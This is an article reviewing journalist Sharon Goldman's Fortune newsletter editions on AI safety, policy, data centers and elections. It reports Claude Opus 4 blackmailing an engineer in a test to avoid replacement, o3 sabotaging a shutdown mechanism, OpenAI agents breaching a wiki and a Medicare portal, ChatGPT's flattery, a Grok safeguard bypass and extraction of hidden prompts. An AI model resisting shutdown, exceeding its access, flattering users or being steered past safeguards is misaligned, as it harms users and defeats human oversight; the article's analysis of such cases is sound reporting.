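# Sharon Goldman's editions of Fortune's Eye on AI newsletter, 2024 to 2026

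## The newsletter and Goldman's part in it

*Eye on AI* is a newsletter about artificial intelligence from *Fortune*, the American business magazine. *Fortune* emails it to subscribers twice a week and posts it on its website. Sharon Goldman joined the magazine as an AI reporter in spring 2024 and wrote for the newsletter until 4 June 2026, sharing the work mainly with Jeremy Kahn, *Fortune*'s AI editor. Her subjects ranged from chatbots that flatter their users to the giant data centers being built on farmland.

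Fortune's *Eye on AI* describes its subject as "how AI is rapidly transforming business". The description starts with the companies that make AI, moves to the Fortune 500, the magazine's yearly ranking of the largest American companies by revenue, and ends with the wider economy and society.

### What an edition contains

An edition is one issue of the newsletter, which Fortune emails to subscribers and posts online. Goldman's last edition, *What Suno’s $5.4 billion valuation says about the future of AI* (2026), is a good example. It opens with the greeting "Welcome to Eye on AI, with AI reporter Sharon Goldman" and a line of teasers for the news further down. The lead essay follows, a signed piece in which the writer gives their own view.

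The essay of 4 June is about Suno, a company whose software turns a text prompt into a finished song. Suno had just raised $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion. Goldman, who had just been at a songwriting retreat in a French château, wrote that she was "not convinced either vision settles the bigger questions about AI music". Much of the rest of the essay comes from other people. The story of hospice patients who leave songs behind for their families is from Suno's blog, and the claim that Suno makes "creation itself a form of entertainment" is from Menlo Ventures, one of its investors. Goldman contrasted these with the lawsuits against Suno. Record labels sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had trained its software on roughly 560 copyrighted works, and in May 2026 they asked the court to let them add more than 61,000 songs. Suno's defense is fair use, the American legal doctrine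 that permits some copying without a license.

Goldman took no side on the law. Her few predictions, which she introduced with "I suspect," were that music would continue to exist along a spectrum of technology use and that more songwriters would try AI for demos. She did not predict whether making songs would become a mass pastime.

The rest of the edition, below her signature, is a digest. It links to five other Fortune articles, two of them by Goldman, and then summarizes three stories from other outlets, such as a *Wall Street Journal* report on delays to a Meta model. A "Numbers" item gives one figure, which that day was the $84.75 billion of stock that Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to sell to help pay for AI infrastructure. The edition ends with a calendar of five events.

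This edition covers research within a news item on the courts rather than in a separate section. The item draws on a study of people who sue without a lawyer, whose share of federal civil cases rose from 11% in 2022 to 16.8% in 2025. In an earlier edition, *Inside Meta’s chaotic AI boomtown in rural Louisiana* (2026), Goldman used the "Numbers" item to report a survey of more than 1,200 students by the research organization RAND. In it, 67% of middle and high school students worried that using AI for schoolwork was eroding their critical thinking, yet 62% of students used it for homework.

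### Goldman's career and the shared byline

Before covering AI, Goldman wrote about enterprise technology, the software and systems that companies buy to run their operations. According to the biography on Fortune's *Sharon Goldman* page, she covered that field for *Business Insider*, *Forbes* and the consulting firm Deloitte. She also freelanced for trade publications, including *Modern Jeweler*. In April 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, she took on the AI beat at VentureBeat, a technology news site. "I panicked at first," she recalled in *A new day, a new dawn, a new role*, the post announcing her move to Fortune two years later.

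Goldman wrote for the newsletter only occasionally before becoming a regular author. In the archive of Fortune's *Eye on AI*, Kahn and another journalist, Sage Lazzaro, alternate between 28 May and 18 July 2024. Goldman's name appears once in that period, beside Kahn's, on a dispatch from the advertising festival at Cannes. She wrote three of the 15 editions Fortune published over the next eight weeks. Lazzaro usually wrote the Thursday edition.

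By the following spring, Goldman usually wrote the Thursday edition. The archive of Fortune's *Eye on AI* lists 53 editions from 17 April to 16 October 2025, one for every Tuesday and Thursday. Goldman wrote 29 of them, Kahn 20, Beatrice Nolan three and Alexei Oreskovic one. Twenty-four of Goldman's editions ran on a Thursday. Her share was smaller by mid-2026, when she wrote four of the 13 editions from 28 April to 9 June, while Kahn wrote five and Nolan four.

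Fortune's general list of newsletters credits *Eye on AI* to Kahn alone. The list gives the newsletter's frequency as "2x a week", so "biweekly" in the footer of Goldman's last edition means twice a week.

Her editions are also easy to confuse with her other work for the magazine, but they can be identified by the "Eye on AI" label or the greeting at the top of the text. Fortune prints two labels above an article on its website, and those on the Suno edition are "Newsletters" and "Eye on AI". The "Newsletters" label is less reliable, because Fortune also puts it on *CEO Daily*, *CFO Daily* and several other newsletters, and omits it from some genuine editions. The Louisiana edition has "AI" in its place, as do five of the 29 items from 2025, including the one of 25 September, headlined "I met Sam Altman in Texas". The "Newsletters" label on a December 2024 article that Fortune credits to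 Goldman and David Meyer is therefore not enough to make it an edition of *Eye on AI*. The "Eye on AI" label or greeting also distinguishes the Louisiana edition, a short essay, from the long feature on the same site that Goldman urges subscribers to read.

### What the 2025 editions were about

The titles roughly show which subjects Goldman focused on. The table counts each of the 29 items once, under the main subject of its title. A title that mentions harmful behavior by a model, or the use of AI to attack or deceive people, goes in the first row even if it also mentions a company or a policy.

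| Subject | Items | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model behavior or misuse | 7 | 1 May, 27 May, 26 June, 10 July, 12 August, 14 August, 18 September |
| AI companies: strategy, money and staff | 5 | 17 April, 12 June, 7 August, 19 August, 9 October |
| Law, policy and geopolitics | 4 | 29 May, 5 June, 22 July, 24 July |
| Data centers, chips and energy | 4 | 8 May, 3 July, 28 August, 25 September |
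| Consumer products | 4 | 24 April, 15 May, 31 July, 16 October |
| Research and the limits of current systems | 4 | 22 May, 17 July, 5 August, 11 September |
| Jobs | 1 | 4 September |

Someone else would classify a few of these items differently. The 26 June item fits its row least well, since its title mentions only a former OpenAI researcher who wants people to start "gaming out AI's future". The 22 July item, on a project in Abu Dhabi, could go under companies. Magazine editors often write the headlines, so a title is better evidence of an item's subject than of Goldman's opinion about it.

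Even so, model behavior and misuse is the largest group, at just under a quarter of the total. It is also the closest to AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse or their own behavior. The 1 May item is about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. The 27 May item is about what the public should learn when a model misbehaves. Developers put much of that information in a system card, the document they publish with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards.

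Only four of the 29 editions are about data centers, which provide compute, the chips and processing time that companies need to train and run AI models. The biggest spenders on data centers are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft that run them on the largest scale. Goldman covered the subject more often toward the end, and three of her last four editions, those of 30 April, 7 May and 14 May 2026, dealt with the building boom or its costs. By then she was also reporting on the data center backlash, the local and political opposition to large AI data centers over power, water, land, noise and cost.

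### Readers, sponsors and conferences

Fortune promotes its newsletters to advertisers by emphasizing how senior their readers are. In a media kit with figures mostly from 2023, it offered brands a place in the habits of "highly engaged C-suite communities", meaning chief executives and the officers just below them. The kit lists 1.6 million subscriptions across all Fortune newsletters, though one person can hold several, and has no separate figure for *Eye on AI*. Fortune has also carried a "Presented By" slot with a sponsor's image at the top of the *Eye on AI* archive page.

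The magazine also runs conferences, and the newsletter both advertises and reports on them. The calendar in Goldman's last edition lists Fortune Brainstorm Tech, in Aspen, first, with an invitation to apply. The Louisiana edition has the same entry and a separate advertisement for the event at the end. In 2025 Kahn devoted two editions to lessons from Fortune's Brainstorm AI conferences. The 13 May edition covered the London conference and the 29 July edition covered the one in Singapore. Goldman also wrote about Brainstorm AI in December 2024, in an article with Meyer whose headline described companies as "growing skeptical about hyped-up promises".

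The executives who read the newsletter are often also its sources and its publisher's customers. This overlap is more likely to affect which questions Goldman asks first in an essay, and it does not show that a sponsor or speaker ever altered her writing. In the Suno essay, she asked whether enough people would use the product to support a "venture-scale business". She treated the copyright suits as a second uncertainty, one that investors "appear willing to look past", whereas a writer for a musicians' magazine would probably have begun with them.

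The Louisiana essay qualifies that reading, because in it Goldman wrote for business readers about people who had little to gain from the AI business. She reported that the hyperscalers planned to spend between $630 billion and $700 billion in 2026, and asked whether that spending would last. But she gave more space to the people of Richland Parish, where rents were climbing and landlords were pushing some tenants out to make room for better-paid construction workers.

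### What Goldman has said about her method

When Goldman joined Fortune in 2024, she said that she leaned on experts in industry and academia and aimed for "balanced and nuanced reporting" on a field she found "increasingly hyped-up and confusing". Most reporters would share these modest aims, but her later remarks are more specific.

Goldman has a habit of trying the products she writes about. For the Suno essay, she had the software write a country song about the essay and judged the result "both weird and impressive". Fortune published her edition of 31 July 2025, on a study aid in ChatGPT, under the headline "I bombed algebra in high school". Subscribers learn from these trials what a tool is like for one curious amateur, but little about how it performs across many users or how it fails.

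Goldman also reports in person from the places she writes about. Two days after the Louisiana edition, she wrote in a subtitle in her personal Substack newsletter, *AI Side Notes with Sharon Goldman*, that "the value of being there in person is only increasing" now that software can generate almost any text. The Louisiana essay includes the kind of detail she meant, such as the name of a new road into Meta's construction site, Far Far Away Lane, and residents' complaints that passing trucks throw rocks at their cars.

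Visiting several sites also let her compare them. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Bare Knuckles and Brass Tacks, for the episode *What the AI datacenter build out looks like from the ground up*, she described the same shock in Louisiana, Texas and Arizona at how fast the projects had arrived. A weakness of reporting from public meetings is that the people who attend are seldom a fair sample of a town.

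Goldman reads *The Economist* and the big newspapers for news and opinion, and uses the social network X to gauge the mood of people in the field. After more than four years on the beat, she still looks up who is behind a post. "There's so many people with very serious agendas," she warned in Bospar's *What One of AI's Best-Sourced Reporters Actually Reads* (2026). Bospar, a public relations firm, published the interview partly to teach publicists how to pitch stories to her. She also uses AI in her work as a research assistant and editor, according to the notes to her interview on The Media Copilot, a podcast about AI and the news business.

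In February 2026, Goldman wrote on Substack that being immersed in AI had not made its turning points "any easier to predict".

### Departure and Ground Level AI

The Suno essay of 4 June 2026 was Goldman's last for the newsletter. Six days later, Roush (2026) reported in *Fortune’s Goldman departing to start new venture* that she was leaving the magazine. In her farewell message, Goldman said she was proud to have covered everything from hyperscalers to frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She also mentioned her first cover story. After she left, Fortune published two more of her articles, a feature on a Texas data center on 16 June and a piece in August on software that chooses between AI models.

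Her new publication, Ground Level AI, is a newsletter and podcast on Substack, with reporting and analysis two or three times a week. She told The Media Copilot that covering AI as a whole had become "like boiling the ocean", and she moved away from covering new model releases. On 16 June, Roush (2026), in *Goldman launches Ground Level AI*, quoted the question she had set for the publication, "What happens when AI meets the real world?" She included in this the infrastructure boom, the experience of companies that adopt AI, security, policy, geopolitics and the consequences for society.

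## Who should judge whether AI is safe: the editions of 2024 and early 2025

In late April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security announced an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, whose 22 members would advise it on protecting power grids, airports and other critical infrastructure from AI threats. Many of the members ran companies that build or sell AI, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Several of these companies were also spending heavily on AI, and Google had just reported $12 billion in capital spending for a single quarter. In her 30 April edition, *Big Tech is pouring hundreds of billions into AI* (2024), Goldman connected this spending to the board's membership and asked whether companies with such clear interests should help regulate their own industry.

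This was her second edition. The oldest page of her Fortune archive lists only ordinary news articles before 16 April 2024, when she stood in for Kahn with *AI leaders tackle tough questions at Fortune Brainstorm AI London* (2024). That first edition is mostly a digest of a conference she had partly watched by livestream, but one of the talks raised the same question. Connor Leahy, a cofounder of the research group EleutherAI, argued that asking Big Tech to police AI was like turning to "oil companies to solve climate change", and he wanted elected governments to do it. Goldman reported his argument without comment.

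### The homeland security board

Goldman quoted a critic of the companies, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who said, "Foxes guarding the hen house is an understatement." Alejandro Mayorkas, the Secretary of Homeland Security, had defended the executives to *The Wall Street Journal*, saying that they understood the board's mission and that it was not about "business development". Neither remark is much of an argument, since Gebru's is a metaphor and Mayorkas was vouching for his own board.

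Goldman gave more space to a complaint from supporters of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. No major open-source developer had a seat on the board. Meta was left out, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, posted, "We were snubbed." Elon Musk's company xAI and the smaller firms Hugging Face and Databricks were also missing. Some investors and software executives suspected that the largest companies welcomed regulation because it would protect their lead. Adding Meta and xAI would have made the board fairer to competitors but worsened the conflicts of interest that Gebru objected to.

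Goldman's conclusion addressed only the open-source complaint. Open-source AI "is not going anywhere", she wrote, so its leaders "will ultimately have to be part of the plan". She never directly answered the question in her headline, although she accepted that a board on infrastructure needed input from the companies that would deploy AI there.

The strongest case for including the companies is that they know how they built their models, usually see failures first, and control the access that any outside tester needs. Goldman's own example illustrates the last point. She cited a *Politico* report that neither OpenAI nor Meta had let the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, test models before release, even though Altman and Musk had agreed the year before to share theirs. She took this as a sign of the limits of voluntary commitments, which it is, but it also shows that evaluators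 cannot do their work without the companies. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, described testing a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2.

Expertise is a much better reason to consult the companies than to let them decide. Two days after the edition, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, replied to Goldman in *Should Big Tech Determine if AI Is Safe?* (2024). It argued that the companies were already deciding, because nobody in the US government had the power to stop them from releasing a model that was not safe enough. The board only gave advice, so it could not have changed this. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on 20 January 2025, and within days the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board.

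The edition gets two dates slightly wrong. Goldman put President Biden's order in November 2023 instead of October, and Altman's appeal to Congress for regulation in June instead of May.

In news articles that Fortune published outside the newsletter that summer, she returned to the question of who checks AI companies. The articles covered departures from OpenAI's safety staff and SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models. Her newsletter edition of 15 August was about a company that had chosen to check very little.

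### Grok's image generator

In mid-August 2024 xAI added image generation to its chatbot Grok, then available to paying users of Musk's social network X. The images came from Flux, a model built by the startup Black Forest Labs. In her edition of 15 August, *Elon Musk touts uncensored AI images on X's chatbot* (2024), Goldman described images people had made of Donald Trump as Rambo, Kamala Harris as a dominatrix standing over Joe Biden, and Musk taking part in a school shooting.

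She also tested Grok herself. It drew Barack Obama in a coffin and Biden kneeling before Trump, but not Harris in handcuffs. A request for Harris as a Nazi produced Harris in a pantsuit and pearls, and several requests for a nude Taylor Swift produced only a clothed Swift "in a professional setting". These limits were not very firm, as Axios reported the same day in *Musk's Grok bot generates AI images with few limits* (2024). An analyst had obtained violent images by telling the chatbot he was doing "medical or crime scene analysis".

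Musk defended Grok in a single line, calling it "the most fun AI in the world!" Goldman noted that he was biased and attributed the fun to a deliberate lack of guardrails. His fans made a more serious case. One praised him for protecting free speech, and many saw Grok as an answer to Google's Gemini, whose image tool Google had paused that year after its attempts at diversity produced Black founding fathers. Goldman named one critic, Alejandra Caraballo, a civil rights lawyer at Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, who called Grok's image generator "reckless" and "irresponsible".

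Goldman herself raised the best reply to the critics, that other free tools could make all of these pictures. She answered that X was different because it was among the most important platforms for political talk, and its owner was campaigning for Trump and could rally hundreds of millions of followers. This is reasonable, because a fake does little harm without an audience. According to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok is a risky experiment in AI content moderation* (2024), though, posts about Grok peaked at 166,000 on the day of her edition, and the shocking images soon lost some of their novelty.

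Governments later entered the dispute because of a different kind of image. In *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, Chan (2026) reported a surge of such pictures of women and children, made without their consent. Nudity was one of the few things Grok had refused to generate for Goldman in 2024, so her test would have wrongly reassured readers about this risk. Judging by its headline, her edition of 30 July was closer to the later problem. Fortune lists it as a piece on Canva's plan to buy a startup "criticized for generating deepfake porn".

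### The election forecast and its test

Five days after the Grok edition, Goldman published *The AI election nightmare is just beginning* (2024), drawing on evidence from the previous week or so. Trump had shared images, some clearly AI-generated, that implied that Taylor Swift had endorsed him. An Iranian group had used ChatGPT to write divisive material about the election, and Grok had given false information about voting. Trump had also falsely claimed that AI had generated the photographs of a large crowd at a Harris rally.

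The last example differs from the others because the photographs were real. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Goldman seemed most worried about this. She saw "an insidious march toward mass self-doubt" and admitted she had begun to question pictures herself.

Under a headline about how things "could get worse", the essay contains two forecasts. Goldman described a new tool that could use a single photograph to put Musk's face on someone else during a live broadcast. She wrote that, combined with a cloned voice, it "could offer next-level opportunities for deepfakes", but gave no date or probability. A firmer forecast came from a panel hosted by the University of Southern California, whose panelists warned that social media companies' cuts to their election integrity teams would lead to a surge of AI-generated media and deepfakes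 before and after the 2024 vote.

Not everyone agreed at the time. The Information published predictions that an "AI election apocalypse" was unlikely in 2024 and that fake audio would disrupt the campaign more than fake photos or videos.

The research on 2024 mostly supports the skeptics. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Their sample came from a journalists' collection of known cases, so it cannot show how many fakes went unnoticed, and it offers little evidence about the self-doubt that Goldman described.

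By late 2025 American campaigns were becoming less restrained in their use of AI. An expert quoted in Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) said the norms of 2024 were starting to erode "in a bipartisan way", and that many laws on AI-generated political content only required disclosure. Nieman Lab, citing Poynter, reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (November 2026) that this spending in the 2026 midterms was more than 3,000 times the 2024 level, which implies about $60,000 in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups ran about 90% of the ads, so the change was less bipartisan than the expert had expected.

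The panel was therefore wrong about paid advertising in 2024 and would have been right one election later. The comparison is imperfect, because the panel's warning also covered social media posts, and an AI-made ad need not deceive anyone. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (October 2026) reported that campaigns in 2026 used AI to replace stock footage as well as to make deepfakes. Goldman's claim about live deepfakes is harder to assess, because she said only that they could happen, and neither the Princeton review nor the advertising count measures them.

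### Costs and the speed of adoption

Fortune labels another newsletter piece from that August, *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring* (2024), as part of "Data Sheet", a separate technology newsletter, not *Eye on AI*. The hidden reason was data labeling, or tagging examples so that a model can learn from them, which was getting more expensive as companies hired doctors and lawyers to do it. *Eye on AI* covered costs on 24 September in *Sam Altman's quest for cheap AI power* (2024), whose headline adds that "the true cost goes beyond money".

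Goldman's 29 October edition, *Researchers disagree about the speed of gen AI adoption* (2024), begins with a survey of just over 5,000 Americans, 40% of whom said they had used generative AI at home or at work. The researchers compared this with personal computers, which 20% of people were using three years after their introduction. Narayanan called the paper a "hype case study" and the real pace of adoption "glacial".

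The two sides were using the same survey. The headline figure counted anyone who had used a tool at all, even a person who had asked ChatGPT for one limerick in the past month. Narayanan preferred the measures of how much people used it:

| Measure in the 2024 survey | Result |
|---|---|
| Adults who had used generative AI at home or at work | 40% |
| Workers who had used it for work in the previous week | 24% |
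| Workers who used it every workday | about 11% |
| Share of all work hours that involved it | 0.5% to 3.5% |

Averaged over all workers, the last row comes to between 12 and 84 minutes in a 40-hour week. Narayanan also objected to the comparison with computers, because people who had paid thousands of dollars for one did not use it just once a month. Both readings are correct but partial. The first row is needed to count how many people have tried the technology, and the last to estimate its effect on output.

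Goldman sided with "the more tempered view" because most of her acquaintances did not use generative AI, though her husband used it heavily. But she expected this to change "relatively quickly", because Google, Apple, Microsoft and Meta were putting AI into products that people already had. Her acquaintances are weak evidence about the country, but her prediction does not depend on them.

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the published version of the paper, reports that by late 2024, 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI. It also reports that 27% of workers had used it for work in the previous week, but only 10% used it every workday. More people were trying the tools, without a matching rise in daily use at work. Her prediction looks sound over a longer period. Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users.

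Goldman used the edition's own headline as an example of what the tools could do for her. She discussed a draft with ChatGPT over several rounds, and then she and her editor "went in a different direction altogether".

### Cuts to public research

The April 2024 edition was about the power of AI companies. *Trump's budget cuts threaten AI research, top scientists warn* (4 March 2025) was about universities, which have much of the expertise outside those companies. Goldman's main source was Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist at New York University whose earlier work helped lead to the Transformer, the design underlying ChatGPT.

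The Trump administration wanted to cap indirect costs, the part of a research grant that pays for buildings, equipment and support staff. Cho argued that AI research would suffer along with everything else, since it depends on the same buildings and staff. His students and postdoctoral researchers were also at risk from wider grant cuts, because universities often pay only a small part of academic researchers' salaries, sometimes 5% to 10%, and grants cover the rest. He expected more of them to leave for industry at a time when hospitals needed people to work on AI in health care. He told those who asked why the government should pay indirect costs at all that universities "often don't have to work on this federally-supported research" and could live on tuition instead.

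Goldman added little in her own voice and quoted nobody who supported the cap. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, defended it by pointing out that large private foundations paid lower rates for indirect costs than the government did, and that universities accepted their money anyway. This is hard to reconcile with Cho's claim that private grants often follow the federal rate, but it doesn't address his concern about who would pay for the buildings if the government paid less.

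Other scientists gave similar warnings. In the University of Chicago's *Federal budget cuts threaten to decimate America's AI superiority*, Rebecca Willett and Henry Hoffmann, two professors Goldman quoted, put total federal spending on AI research at "well under $4 billion" a year. That is less than a third of what Google spent on capital projects in the single quarter Goldman cited in April 2024. Lin and Hsiao reported in *Top AI experts warn Trump's budget cuts threaten US tech leadership* that Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, two of the best-known American AI researchers, later objected to the administration's proposed 2026 budget.

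When Goldman wrote, a temporary court order was blocking the cap in the 22 states that had sued. A federal judge in Boston issued a nationwide injunction the next day and made it permanent in April 2025.

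## Model behavior, misuse and federal policy, April to September 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card of about 120 pages. In one test described in the card, the model threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down, and the test made headlines within a day. Goldman had asked in 2024 who should judge whether AI is safe. Anthropic had now judged its own model and published the awkward results, and in her edition of 27 May, *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (2025), she argued that its competitors should be just as open.

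### The blackmail test

According to Anthropic's system card, testers asked the model to act as an assistant at an invented company and gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace the model with another AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. They also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They left it no options except to accept its replacement or blackmail the engineer.

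Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system shared its values and was more capable, and did so more often when they implied that the new system had different values. Earlier Claude models also tried blackmail, but less often.

The 84% rate comes from a scenario that Anthropic built to draw out blackmail, so it is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. When the model had other ways to argue for its survival, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic described extreme actions like blackmail as "rare and difficult to elicit" in the finished model, though more common than in its predecessors. The model nearly always described its actions openly. The company concluded that its findings did not amount to "a major new risk".

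A later Anthropic study makes the result harder to dismiss as play-acting. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people far more when it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was real. But Anthropic acknowledged that its artificial prompts placed many important facts right next to each other. Few real inboxes are like that, and a model may treat a conspicuous secret as something it is supposed to use.

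Press coverage of the test varied widely. Fortune's story, Nolan's *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (2025), mentioned a "fictional test" in its opening summary but not in its headline. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) also left the test out of its headline. The headline of Shibu's *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* (2025), in Entrepreneur magazine, went furthest by presenting a forced choice in a fictional office as a prediction about the reader, although the article later mentioned the test scenario.

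### Goldman's case for disclosure

People Goldman knew had called the results "scary" and "crazy", but she used the word "transparent" and wanted more transparency from every AI company. She argued that developers would "breed mistrust, slow adoption, and frustrate efforts to address risk" if they hid problems they found before release, and that researchers and governments needed the information to keep up. But she thought it was unhelpful to turn every safety issue into "a salacious headline about AI gone rogue", and she asked companies, researchers and the media to explain what the tests meant.

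Her explanation was better than most. She told readers that the company was fictional and that the scenario forced a dilemma, but she left out the model's preference for ethical means, probably the most useful context in the system card.

Goldman also raised the main objection, that other companies might conclude it was safer to say less. Anthropic had received "a great deal of backlash" on social media, particularly over another test, in which the model reported its users' wrongdoing to the authorities. Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *Claude 4 You* quotes David Manheim, who compares the problem to only one car company publishing how many people its cars killed or injured. That company would look extremely unsafe, but it would also have the clearest incentive to bring the number down.

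Goldman gave two examples of companies already holding back information. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model, and Google had published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. (She dated Google's card to March, but her 17 April edition had reported it as that day's news.) Both cases came before the coverage of Claude Opus 4, so the backlash against Anthropic cannot have caused them.

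Goldman answered that secrecy would not keep the public safe. That gives the public a good reason to want disclosure, but it doesn't change the incentives of a company that expects bad headlines. Anthropic's Michael Gerstenhaber told her that openness would start a "race to the top", which assumes that customers reward openness. A better reply is that silence gives a company only limited protection. Palisade Research, an outside firm, had just reported that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, and IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test* quoted an Anthropic researcher who said of the blackmail, "It's not just Claude." A rule requiring every developer to publish would remove the penalty for going first. Goldman wanted to "hold AI companies accountable" but proposed no such rule, and she admitted that nobody had yet worked out how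 to combine openness with context.

Anthropic later tried to make its account more credible by letting METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, read the redacted passages of a pilot risk report covering Claude Opus 4 and comment on whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025).

### Disclosure in 2026

A year later, the disclosures were about real incidents. In early September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hijacked a German wiki forum. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Less than two weeks later, the company published six incident reports, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It was also introducing a process for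 staff to report safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The timing suggests that press exposure pushed OpenAI to be more open, though the company may already have been planning the framework.

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company rated two of the newest cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. In June an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

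These cases strengthen Goldman's argument but also show a gap in it. Her essay criticized late system cards but did not discuss how quickly a company should report an incident. The test results she wrote about mostly matter to researchers and officials. An organization whose systems an agent has entered needs to know quickly to protect itself, so a full report three months later is of limited use.

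Goldman's complaint about headlines also still applied. Fortune, which she had left in June, wrote of "agents going rogue", while ABC News covered the same six reports under a calmer headline, *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026). The word "rogue" was easier to defend in 2026, though, than it had been for a model in a fictional office scenario.

### ChatGPT's flattery

A few weeks before the Anthropic edition, Goldman wrote about a model that misbehaved with real users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and people soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025), her edition of 1 May, Goldman said she had asked the chatbot for feedback on an outline and it had called her material "amazing" and "a game-changer". She enjoyed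 the praise until she wondered whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate.

The cause is how developers train chatbots. They often use people's reactions to train a reward model, a second program that scores answers, and then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. People like agreement as well as accuracy, and if they reward agreement often enough, the chatbot learns to agree with them even when they are wrong.

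OpenAI's update made this worse. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI said it had relied too heavily on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give in ChatGPT. This new signal weakened other reward models that had kept flattery in check. Some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but the company released it because users in trials liked it. Those trials measured much the same approval that had caused the problem, so they were a poor safeguard.

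Goldman's edition came out before OpenAI published that fuller explanation. Her best clue came from a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions from before and after the rollback. The earlier instructions were to match the user's "vibe", and the later ones were to avoid flattery. Goldman correctly suspected that the problem had a deeper cause than a few words of instruction.

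Goldman cited two experts on why sycophancy had no easy fix. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford computer scientist, said that fully solving the problem would require developers to substantially change how they build and train models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that training against flattery might only teach a model not to flatter "when it'll be obvious". OpenAI had already published guidelines against sycophancy in its models, but the updated model still flattered users.

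Some models may flatter less than others. OpenAI undid the worst of the flattery within days by going back to an older version, and Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 found an agreeable manner but "no serious sycophancy". The experts said that nobody knew how to remove the tendency completely.

The edition ends with a joke about ChatGPT approving of Goldman's outfits. Willison, whom she also quoted, was more worried that people would make "meaningful life decisions" on advice meant to please them. The day after the edition, OpenAI shared that concern in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), acknowledging that the update had also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

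### Role-playing a superintelligence

Adler was also the subject of Goldman's 26 June edition, *Why this former OpenAI researcher thinks it's time to start gaming out AI's future* (2025). He had left OpenAI in January, saying he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". He had recently joined 11 other people for a five-hour exercise about superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence. The organizer was the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a couple of years. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, is Adler's friend and former colleague.

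Each participant plays a character, such as the US president, the Chinese government, a leading AI company or the press, and tries to negotiate as that character realistically would. Each round lasts 30 minutes and covers a few months of the scenario. Players roll dice when an outcome is unclear. Adler played the AI itself, which became more capable in every round. His roll determined that the AI would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good, though it would not be evil. A second player later joined as a rogue AI in Chinese hands.

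The exercise is meant to teach people how events might interact if AI develops very quickly, and which decisions would matter. Adler was most surprised that the main struggle was among AI systems rather than between them and humans. He concluded that people should monitor the messages that AI agents send each other. He also wanted developers to adopt controls like those companies use against dishonest employees, which work even when an insider means harm.

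That second recommendation is sensible whether or not the scenario is realistic. The first lesson is less well supported, because it comes from a single session in which the organizers had set the pace of AI progress in advance. Another roll of the dice might have led to a different outcome. Such an exercise can show that nobody knows who would be in charge of a decision, but not how likely superintelligence is or how one would behave. In his post, *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler admitted that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be.

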